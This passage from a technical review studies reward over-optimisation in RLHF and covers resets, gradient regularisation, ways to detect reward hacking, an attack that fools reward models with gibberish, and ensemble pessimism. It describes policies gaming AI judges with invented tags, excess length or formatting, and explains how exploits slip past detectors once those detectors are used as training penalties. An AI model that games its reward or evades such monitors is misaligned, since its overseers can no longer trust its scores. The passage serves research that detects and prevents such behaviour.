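| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resetting the reference model raised the win rate by 8 to 16 points for three of the models but did not help the largest Qwen model. With resets, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model beat the 2.8-billion-parameter one trained without them. Ackermann and colleagues speculate that resets help by keeping the policy away from narrow peaks in a reward model's scores. Trust Region DPO barely differed from DPO, which has no separate reward model.

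For Pythia 1B, no beta with a fixed reference model matched the gold reward achieved with resets. In one comparison, the run with resets used a beta of 0.3 and the fixed-reference run used 0.06, so the formula predicts the same optimum for both after five rounds. The proxy rewards were similar by step 1,200, but the gold reward was much higher with resets.

In a stricter test, the researchers kept the original reference model and lowered the penalty by dividing beta by the current round number, which gives the same ideal optimum in every round as resetting the reference model. This worked better than a fixed beta, but not as well as resets. The remaining advantage of resets must therefore come from how training proceeds rather than from the ideal optimum. One possible reason is that 200 steps are too few to reach that optimum. The next reference model is then whatever policy training has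 produced, so the two methods no longer aim for the same distribution.

### Flat optima and reward accuracy

Ackermann and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, which is that resets lead to flatter optima. An optimum is flat if small changes to the policy's weights barely lower its reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot. To measure sharpness, they added 32 random perturbations to the weights and recorded the largest drop in proxy reward. They also sampled pairs of responses from the current policy, labeled them with the gold model, and computed the proxy reward model's Bradley-Terry loss on those pairs.

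In a Pythia 1B run, the size of the policy's gradient jumped at the start of each round, while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and both the sharpness and the proxy's loss fell with it. The next round therefore began where the reward model was more accurate. This fits another finding, that longer intervals between resets gave more gold reward for a given KL divergence. The experiments used a reset interval of 200 steps because 400 took too much computation.

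The theory behind this explanation assumes that true quality changes gradually. Suppose the true rewards of two responses can differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them. If two responses are within a distance $\delta$, but the proxy scores them more than $K$ apart, with $K > L\delta$, then the proxy must be wrong about the difference. If such pairs make up a fraction $P$ of those the policy produces, the proxy's loss exceeds the true reward's loss by at least

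$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\, P$$

For example, suppose two answers differ only slightly in formatting, so their true rewards can differ by at most 0.5, but the proxy scores them 3 points apart. If a tenth of all pairs are like this, the excess loss is at least 0.022. Ackermann and colleagues prove that flatness in the policy's weights limits how often such pairs can occur.

The proof applies to a policy that chooses continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, from a normal distribution with fixed variance. A language model chooses discrete tokens, and there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two answers. True quality can also change abruptly, since altering one digit can make a correct maths answer wrong.

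Flatness rules out only one kind of error. If a reward model overrates every fluent summary with invented details, small changes in wording won't lower the score, so the maximum is flat and the policy can converge there.

### Gradient regularisation

Resets make the optimum flatter only indirectly and need many training steps. Ackermann and colleagues therefore also penalise the size of the gradient itself, a technique called gradient regularisation, and drop the KL penalty. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the training loss, which falls as the proxy reward rises. At each step, the training code computes the gradient at the current weights $\phi$, moves the weights a small distance along it, and computes the gradient again:

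$$g_1 = \nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi), \qquad g_2 = \nabla\mathcal{L}(\phi + \varepsilon g_1)$$

It then restores the original weights and updates them with

$$g = g_1 + \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g_2 - g_1)$$

The difference between the gradients, divided by $\varepsilon$, approximates the gradient of half the squared gradient norm, so $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the loss has curvature $h$ along the gradient, the correction multiplies the gradient by about $1 + \gamma h$. When the reward climbs more and more steeply, $h$ is negative and the correction shrinks the gradient. With $\gamma = 0.03$ and $h = -20$, the gradient shrinks to 40% of its original size.

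Both gradients use the same sampled responses, so the method adds little computing time. In the team's maths experiments, an update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

The main preference experiment used AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions. The team used GPT-4.1 nano to label the comparisons and measure how often the policy's answers beat the reference answers. They stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training.

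| Training | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every model size, while resets showed no consistent advantage over an ordinary KL penalty. The largest gain was for the 3-billion-parameter model, for which the team tried only two values of beta. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they repeated the whole process, including supervised fine-tuning and reward model training, with three random seeds. The average win rate was 32.6% with gradient regularisation, 30.4% with the KL penalty and 30.6% with resets. Win rates varied more between seeds than between methods, ranging from 25.1% to 38.5%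 with the KL penalty. Resets beat gradient regularisation, 42.4% to 40.2%, on the seed with the most accurate reward model.

The evidence for gradient regularisation is weaker on TL;DR, where resets did well. Its best result with Pythia 1B was 58.4%, in single-seed tests of implementation choices. In the main TL;DR experiment, the same model reached 62.2% with a KL penalty and 78.1% with resets. The training settings may have differed, so these results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that the AlpacaFarm ranking may not hold on other tasks.

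The team also trained policies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using two versions of the reward. In one, a program checked the answer. In the other, Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct scored correctness from 1 to 5, with access to the right answer. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Program, 0.5B policy | Program, 1.5B policy | AI judge, 0.5B policy | AI judge, 1.5B policy |
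|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without regularisation, policies learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and inventing HTML tags, and the 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell to 1.9%. The gradient grew as the 0.5-billion-parameter policy began exploiting the judge, so a growing gradient may be a warning sign. With gradient regularisation, training this smaller policy with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge took 84 minutes and matched the accuracy of an 88-minute unregularised run with a 4-billion-parameter judge.

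The program's reward also had a weakness, because it gave up to 3 points for formatting but only up to 2 for a correct answer. The unregularised 0.5-billion-parameter policy concentrated on the formatting. With gradient regularisation, the policy followed the format slightly less well but solved more problems.

The KL penalty may have been too strong in these tests. The team did not tune beta for maths and used 0.05, which is 50 times the value used for DeepSeek-R1. The comparison with unregularised training is fairer, because the team tried the same two learning rates for both methods. The team did not test resets on maths.

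The best evidence for the proposed mechanism comes from a TL;DR run with Qwen2.5 0.5B. Under strong gradient regularisation, the reward model's loss on the policy's responses fell below its value at the start of training. The policy had moved to responses that the reward model scored more accurately than those of the initial policy, even though the comparisons came from the initial policy. Neither the KL penalty nor resets had this effect. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation could cause reward hacking on a reward model with flat but wrong maxima, where a small gradient would be misleading, but they did not see this in their experiments.

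### Errors carried into the next reference model

A moving reference model can also preserve mistakes. If the reward differs between rounds, the earlier derivation gives

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r_1(x,y) + \dots + r_k(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Errors that vary at random between rounds partly cancel in the sum, but a frozen reward model repeats the same errors in every round, so they accumulate. This is why response C took over in the summarisation example. Once a reset has made an exploit common under the reference model, the penalty also discourages moving away from it.

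In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) argue that errors accumulate in this way in iterative DPO, where each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference model. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on dialogue for three rounds, with new preference labels between rounds, and deliberately flipped some of the labels. To reduce the accumulation of errors, they propose a reference model that averages the weights of all the policies so far, including the initial one. Training sets each policy's share of the average so that the merged model favours the preferred responses, and an entropy bonus keeps any one policy from dominating the average. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 nano preferred each policy's answers to the initial model's.

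| Labels flipped | Iterative DPO, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Merged reference, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

With clean labels, iterative DPO kept improving. With 10% or 30% of the labels flipped, its performance peaked in the second round. Merging helped a lot at these noise levels, but hardly at all when half the labels were flipped, which made the labels as a whole uninformative.

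These results show that noisy labels can harm later rounds, but not that updating the reference model causes the harm. Testing that would require runs that use the same new data but keep the initial model as the reference throughout, which Fu and Xue do not report. The label flips were random in each round, so merging the policies should partly cancel their effects. But merging gained 6.9 points with clean labels and 8.7 points with 10% of the labels flipped, so most of its benefit probably has another cause. Learning the shares did matter, since a simple average of the policies reached only 63.7% with 10% of the labels flipped.

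### Staying close to both the initial and the current policy

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, let the reference model move but keep it tied to the initial one. Their objective penalises distance from both the initial policy $\pi_0$ and the current policy $\pi_t$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\Big(\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big)$$

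The two penalties are equivalent to one penalty towards a blended reference model, proportional to $\pi_0^{\alpha}\,\pi_t^{1-\alpha}$. The optimum is therefore

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\;\pi_t(y \mid x)^{1-\alpha}\;e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If every round reaches this optimum, each one keeps a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the policy's log ratio to the initial policy and adds $r/\beta$. The sum converges to $r/(\alpha\beta)$, so the policy settles at the optimum of a single run with a fixed penalty of weight $\alpha\beta$. Any advantage over that single run must again come from how training reaches the optimum. Plain resets have no such limit. In the summarisation example, with $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the probability of response C stops rising at 37%, whereas four rounds with plain resets bring it to 94%.

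He and colleagues first added the double penalty to PPO. On a helpfulness task, the resulting policies won 58.5% of comparisons against ordinary PPO, and 60.4% when they also kept PPO's clipping.

Their main method, Dual-regularized Advantage Regression (DAR), replaces reinforcement learning with weighted imitation. The policy writes several responses, then trains to imitate each one with the weight

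$$\left(\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}\right)^{\alpha} e^{A/\beta}$$

where $A$ measures how far the response's reward is above average. If a response has become 1,000 times more likely than it was under the initial policy, the first factor halves its weight at $\alpha = 0.1$. DAR also caps the weight, and a cap of 20 worked best. At a beta of 0.05, which the team used when varying $\alpha$, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average reaches the cap unless the first factor lowers its weight. DAR therefore gives many above-average responses the same weight, and the formula for the optimum describes it only loosely.

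The team trained Qwen2-7B on summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness, with a larger Qwen model providing the reward. GPT-4 Turbo preferred DAR's responses to the initial model's 92.4% of the time on average, compared with 85.2% for GRPO. Most of the difference came from summaries, where DAR beat the initial model 98.3% of the time and GRPO 83.0%. The two methods were almost equal on harmlessness, at 85.8% and 85.5%. DAR changes both the penalty and the training method, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the moving reference. When the team combined the double penalty with a more conventional reinforcement learning update, the reward collapsed during training.

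In DAR, lowering $\alpha$, which weakens the tie to the initial policy, improved results but made responses longer. With $\alpha$ at zero, the policy began to exploit the reward with needlessly long responses, 8% of which lacked the token that ends an answer. Ackermann and colleagues' resets also cut the tie to the initial policy, but they raised gold reward in most of the TL;DR runs. DAR updates the reference at every step, while Ackermann and colleagues waited 200 steps between resets, so the time between updates may matter as much as the tie to the initial policy.

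## How can exploitation be detected during training?

The proxy reward keeps rising after true quality starts to fall, so detecting over-optimisation requires either a second measurement of quality or a signal that is easier to measure and changes when quality does. A developer can also look for exploitable errors in the reward model before training starts.

### Scoring the policy with a second judge

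The most direct check is to score some of the policy's responses at regular intervals with a judge that plays no part in training. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models an AI judge's score as the true reward plus a bias $B$ plus noise. If two judges score the same responses and the noise averages zero, the true reward cancels in the difference:

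$$\mathbb{E}[J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{held-out}}] = \mathbb{E}[B_{\text{train}}] - \mathbb{E}[B_{\text{held-out}}]$$

The gap between the two judges' scores grows if the policy learns to exploit a bias that only the training judge has. A bias that both judges share cancels out, so it doesn't show up in the gap.

In their rubric experiments, Yang and colleagues treated divergence between the scores as the warning sign, not the size of the gap. They also tracked the full-rubric reward on training-style prompts to check that a remedy wasn't merely slowing training.

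In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured exploitation by checking the training judge's decisions against a panel of three other judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge. Every 25 steps, they identified the rubric criteria that the training judge had newly marked as satisfied since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected.

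| Training judge | Agreement with panel (medical, science) | Exploitation rate, medical | Exploitation rate, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9%, 75.8% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1%, 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend | 19–28%, no trend |

The trend is more informative than the level, because random mistakes by the training judge would keep producing some new credits that the panel rejects even if the policy stopped changing. The difference between the two judges also appeared on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with doctor-written rubrics. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B improved until the end.

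People could replace the panel, but detecting a small decline takes many labels. Suppose people compare the policy's answers with the initial model's, and the policy wins about half the time. They would need about 770 comparisons at each of two checkpoints for a 5-point fall in the win rate to exceed the 95% margin of error.

### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Because a panel is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a signal that needs no judge. They put the rubric into the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. The self-internalization gap is the average log probability per token that the policy gives these answers without the rubric, minus the average with it. If a typical token has a probability of 50% with the rubric and 40% without it, the gap is $\ln(0.4/0.5) = -0.22$. The gap approaches zero as the policy learns to write without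 the rubric what it would write with it.

In all four runs, the gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, both happened midway through training, while the training judge's score peaked at the end. The gap's correlation with the panel score was at least 0.91 in every run, but this is weaker evidence than the timing because two curves that both rise and then level off will correlate strongly anyway. Each setting had only one training run.

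The gap measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, so it can't detect a flaw in the rubric itself. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept shrinking until the end. When the panel judges used the rubric, they preferred the final policy to the initial model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same judges preferred the initial model on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, they rated the final policy 1.07 points better for completeness, but 0.85 points worse for factual correctness and 2.91 points worse for conciseness.

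Mahmoud and colleagues suggest the reason is that the rubrics put about 90% of their weight on what an answer should contain and under 9% on checking facts or avoiding faults. Listing required facts is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can mislead. The judges may have their own biases without a rubric, such as a preference for short answers, but their reversal shows that the choice of judge matters less when every judge uses the same incomplete rubric.

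### Statistics that training already produces

KL divergence takes almost no compute to monitor, but it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not whether the change is harmful. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies on learned reward models that score camera images. Policies that had learned to act on the wrong object had about the same KL divergence from the initial policy as policies whose rewards had not encouraged this. In the runs where the failure spread, it became more common as the divergence grew. KL divergence can therefore help track a known exploit, but it can't show whether a policy has one.

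In the Pythia experiments with DPO, neither training loss nor implicit reward accuracy tracked win rates. In one maths run, exploitation coincided with a growing gradient. Disagreement between several reward models may also signal exploitation, but models trained on the same comparisons may make the same mistake.

### Outliers inside the reward model

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, look for exploits in a reward model's internal representation. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response $y$ into a vector $s$ and computes the reward from that vector alone. For each comparison, training maximises

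$$\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(s \mid y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the rewards of the preferred and dispreferred responses. The first term favours vectors that predict the judges' choices. The second penalises information about the response, which encourages the model to discard details that don't help with the prediction.

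To detect exploits, the team computes vectors for responses from the supervised model and finds their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a policy response is then

$$D^2 = (s - \mu)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)$$

This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the supervised model's responses vary little. Suppose the vectors have two independent coordinates with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A response 2 units from the mean along the first coordinate has $D^2 = 1$, and one 2 units away along the second has $D^2 = 16$. If the supervised model's vectors are normally distributed, 61% of its responses are at least as unusual as the first response, but only 0.03% are at least as unusual as the second.

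The Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP) is the share of policy responses so far from the mean of the supervised model's responses that fewer than 1% of the supervised model's own responses would be as far away. It should therefore start near 1%. The first version of InfoRM proposed an earlier measure, the cluster separation index, in 2024.

Miao and colleagues tested MOP on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained with PPO. GPT-4 labelled a response as an exploit if it was overly cautious, off-target, or verbose and repetitive. On 15 datasets, these responses were clear outliers in InfoRM's vectors, while the policies' other responses stayed close to the supervised model's. MOP was low early in training and then rose sharply. Win rates fell late in training for policies trained on an ordinary reward model.

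The method requires training InfoRM because outliers in the ordinary reward model's representation did not reliably correspond to exploits. The choice of distance also mattered, since neither Euclidean nor cosine distance separated the exploits clearly.

GPT-4 searched for familiar kinds of exploit, so the experiment doesn't show whether MOP would catch an unfamiliar one. Like KL divergence, MOP measures departure from the supervised model, so it can flag a new kind of good answer and miss an exploit that the supervised model already produces often. The reward and the distance also depend on the same vector, so if InfoRM represents a summary with an invented detail the same way as an accurate one, both summaries get the same reward and distance.

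### Attacking the reward model before training

Another approach is to search for exploits deliberately. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to produce nonsense that a reward model scores highly. This attacker writes a response, and a fixed mapping replaces its tokens with others, which destroys the meaning. The mapping either decodes the attacker's token IDs with another model's vocabulary or shuffles the vocabulary at random. The reward model scores the result together with the prompt, and GRPO trains the attacker to raise that score, without a KL penalty.

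The attacks targeted two versions of Skywork-Reward-V2, one based on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3 8B. The Llama version ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. A response counted as a success if it scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. The evaluation covered 800 responses to 100 prompts.

| Text | Llama version: mean score | Success | Qwen version: mean score | Success |
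|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1.0% |
| Attack, other model's vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Attack, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

Testing these reward models only on random text would miss their weakness to nonsense. Before training, the shuffled-vocabulary attack succeeded on the Llama version only 1.1% of the time, so it took optimisation to find the weakness. Scoring only part of a response could also miss it. When attacks on the Llama version used the other model's vocabulary, the first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, while the full 2,048 tokens scored over 30.

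The attack finds responses that a reward model scores highly, but ordinary training would not necessarily find them. An ordinary policy starts from sensible text and is usually trained with a KL penalty. Suppose the reference model gives each token of a 2,048-token nonsense response a probability of one in 1,000. A policy that always produced that response would have a KL divergence of about 14,100 nats from the reference model. At a beta of 0.05, the penalty would be 707 points, far more than the 26 points by which the best attack beats GPT-5's answers. At a beta of 0.001, the penalty would be only 14 points, so the nonsense would still score higher overall. Anyone who read the output would notice this exploit at once, but an exploit that looks like good work would be harder to spot.

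### Predicting which failures will grow

Luo and colleagues studied an exploit of that less obvious kind. They trained a simulated robot's policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that scores images of each attempt. Successes rose by 10.2 percentage points, but failures from opening the upper drawer rose by 10.9. With a reward based on the simulator's record of the drawer's position, successes rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. The difference also appeared on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures made up 24.2% of 120 trials after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

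Monitoring average quality would not have caught this, since the success rate improved. The reward model also looked accurate, scoring a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. Most failures made little progress and were easy to recognise, but when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, the model scored the success higher only 54% of the time.

The formula for the optimum predicts which failures will become more common. In the earlier covariance rule, let $g$ be 1 for attempts of type $c$ and 0 for all others, so that its average is the type's share $p_c$. With $t = 1/\beta$, the rule becomes

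$$\frac{dp_c}{dt} = p_c\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r \mid c] - \mathbb{E}[r]\big)$$

A type of failure therefore becomes more common if its average reward is above the overall average, even if successes score higher. Before training, the average rewards were 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. If every attempt earned the average for its type, a beta of 0.5 would raise successes from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. The measured shares after training were 27% and 25%. That beta is only an illustration, but the formula predicts that both shares rise at first for any reward with these averages.

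The check takes one round of 120 to 512 attempts by the initial policy, while a training run uses 5,040. Someone labels each attempt by type, the reward model scores each one, and the developer compares the average scores. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the correct cube. The relevant comparison for decoy attempts was therefore with successes rather than with all attempts.

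| Task and reward | Average reward of wrong-object failures | Average to compare with | Prediction | Share of wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Grow (made after training) | 14% to 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Grow | 14% to 26% |
| Drawer, corrected Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | Not grow | 14% to 16% |
| Stacking, Robometer | 0.67 | 0.55 | Grow | 20% to 69% |
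| Stacking, corrected Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | Not grow | 20% to 0% |

To compute the corrected reward, the team returned every object the instruction didn't name to its original place, rendered the images again and rescored them. The predictions were right in all nine studies, and the team made seven of those predictions before training. The studies share two tasks and a few reward models, so they are not nine independent tests. The developer also has to know which behaviours replace one another.

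Luo and colleagues did not test language models, though they cite a 2026 study that used the same condition to explain how RLHF increases flattery. In the summarisation example, the average proxy reward under the reference model is 0.57. Response C scores 4 and would appear about ten times in 512 samples, so the check would flag it. But 512 samples have only a 0.05% chance of including a one-in-a-million exploit. The check can't predict that a failure will grow if the initial policy never produces it or nobody thinks to label it.

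### Stopping, rolling back and relabelling

The simplest response to an alarm is to stop training. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping jobs automatically on platforms that run many of them, based on each job's scores on downstream evaluations. In simulations with both healthy and exploiting runs, 98% of the runs it stopped were exploiting the reward, and it stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point stopped far too many healthy runs, and stopping runs when the training loss leveled off missed many more exploiting runs.

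The 98% depends on how common exploitation is. If one run in 100 exploited the reward, and the detector caught every such run but also stopped 1.5% of healthy ones, only 40% of its alarms would be correct. *EvalStop* leaves tests on real training runs to future work.

An alarm based on falling quality goes off only after quality has peaked, so developers need saved checkpoints to return to. Going back to step 200 in the GPT-4o-mini medical run would recover a HealthBench score of 0.293. But stopping early can't improve on a run's own peak, and the policy trained with the better judge reached 0.316.

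If training resumes from the saved checkpoint with the same reward, the policy is likely to learn the same exploit again. Luo and colleagues found that gentler optimisation only slowed the growth of wrong-object failures, and concluded that the reward has to change. One way to change it is to collect new comparisons, and a detector can help choose which responses to compare. For example, if exploits appear in 1% of all responses and half of flagged responses, a random sample of 500 responses would include about five exploits, while 500 flagged responses would include about 250.

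### When the detector becomes part of the reward

A detector can also serve as a penalty during training. Miao and colleagues subtract a multiple of the Mahalanobis distance from the reward. On harmlessness prompts, GPT-4 preferred the resulting Llama 2 7B policy in 39.2% of comparisons and a policy trained on InfoRM without the penalty in 16.3%. On helpfulness prompts the difference was small, 28.2% to 24.2%. MOP also stayed low, but this is not independent evidence, because the policy was trained to reduce the distance on which MOP is based. The win rates are better evidence, and they give no sign that the policy had learned to evade the penalty.

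Using a detector as a training penalty could hide exploitation if the detector misses some exploits. Suppose response C in the summarisation example is split into two exploits, each with a reference probability of 1% and a score of 4, and the detector recognises only the first. At beta = 0.5, the optimal policy produces an exploit 94% of the time and the detector flags 47% of all responses, which is a clear warning. If the detector is then used as a penalty that lowers the first exploit's score to its true value of −1, the policy still produces an exploit 88% of the time, nearly always the second, but the detector flags fewer than one response in 10,000.

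A detector tends to miss more exploitation when it has more in common with the reward model. Different models can make similar mistakes even without sharing training data. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but each type of error made up nearly the same share of both models' mistakes. Both, for example, accepted answers that met only one part of a two-part criterion. According to a survey by Wang and colleagues, updating the evaluator does not necessarily help, because evaluators and policies that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

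Keeping a detector out of the reward avoids most, but not all, of this pressure. Miao and colleagues also use MOP to tune InfoRM's settings and to decide when to stop training, and choosing the run with the lowest MOP favours runs whose exploits MOP fails to detect. Choosing among 20 runs puts far less pressure on MOP than thousands of gradient updates would, and a judge not used in the selection can evaluate the chosen run.

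## Can the objective be made to distrust responses the data do not cover?

A detector used as a penalty lowers the reward only of the exploits it detects. Pessimism, a principle from offline reinforcement learning, lowers the reward of every response that the data leave uncertain, even if no one has seen a policy exploit it.

### Optimising a lower estimate

Suppose the reward model's score $\hat r(y)$ is within $u(y)$ of the true reward $g(y)$. A pessimistic objective replaces the score with the lower estimate $L(y) = \hat r(y) - u(y)$. In the summarisation example, judges compared A with B but never saw C, so the uncertainty might be 0.2 for A and B and 5 for C. At beta = 1, the optimum changes as follows:

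| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's score | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Uncertainty | 0.2 | 0.2 | 5 |
| Lower estimate | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1 |
| Optimal policy for the score | 45.7% | 16.8% | 37.5% |
| Optimal policy for the lower estimate | 72.7% | 26.8% | 0.5% |

Pessimism raises the mean true reward from 0.08 to 0.72, but if C's true reward had been 4, pessimism would have lowered the mean from 1.96 to 0.75. The result also depends on the uncertainty estimate. With an uncertainty of 1 instead of 5, C would still get 21% of the probability.

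A short argument shows why the lower estimate helps. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest average lower estimate, and let $\pi$ be any other policy. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[g] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[L] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[L] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]$$

The lower estimate never exceeds the true reward and is never more than $2u$ below it. Because $\hat\pi$ maximises this estimate, it can fall short of $\pi$ only by an amount that depends on how uncertain $\pi$'s responses are. Theorists call this a single-policy coverage guarantee, because the data need to cover only one good policy. When a policy maximises the plain score, its shortfall can also include the uncertainty of its own responses, so a guarantee requires all-policy coverage, meaning data that cover every policy training might reach.

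The KL penalty, whose effects *Pessimism's Paradox* tested, is conservative in a different sense, because it ignores how well the data cover a response.

### Ensembles of reward models

A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five on the same comparisons. They changed only the random seed, which sets the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. They then combined the scores in three ways: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance,

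$$R(y) = \bar r(y) - \lambda\, \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(y) - \bar r(y)\big)^2$$

where $k$ is the number of reward models. The best value of $\lambda$ in their best-of-n tests was 0.5. The following scores are invented to show how the rules differ:

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.9, 1, 1.1, 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
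| C, if one model recognises the flaw | −1, 3, 4, 4.5, 5 | 3.1 | −1 | 0.78 |
| C, if no model does | 3.5, 3.8, 4, 4.2, 4.5 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.94 |

If only one of the five models gives C a low score, the minimum and the variance penalty rank A above C, but the mean does not. If all five overrate C, every rule ranks it first.

Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao, Schulman and Hilton, with a policy of 1.4 billion parameters and a gold reward model of 7 billion. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human judges. With best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 samples, all three rules achieved a higher final gold reward than single reward models, by about 30% with clean labels and up to 75% with noisy ones. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, while the mean did when the labels were noisy.

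PPO was harder to control. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum or penalising its variance reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss in performance. A single reward model with noisy labels needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the final gold reward considerably. In these runs, the KL penalty could therefore be 20 times weaker with the ensemble.

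The main limitation is also that the five models differ only in their seeds. They share their pre-training, comparisons and training settings, so they are likely to extrapolate in similar ways. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites the conclusion of Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) that ensembles mitigate reward hacking without eliminating it, since every member may overrate the same unfamiliar responses. The paper's own runs with four reward models fit this account. Policies trained with the variance penalty produced answers close to the maximum length, as did policies trained on a single model. Presumably all four models scored longer answers higher, which left little variance to penalise. Using the minimum of the four scores instead produced shorter answers.

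A full ensemble also multiplies the memory and computation needed for scoring. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by giving one reward model three scoring layers. In PPO runs with a policy and proxy of 1.3 billion parameters, this model and an ensemble of three separate models led to similar gold rewards. The shared model needed one pass through the comparisons, while each separate model was trained for three passes. But an error in the shared part of the network affects all three scores.

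### Uncertainty from a single reward model

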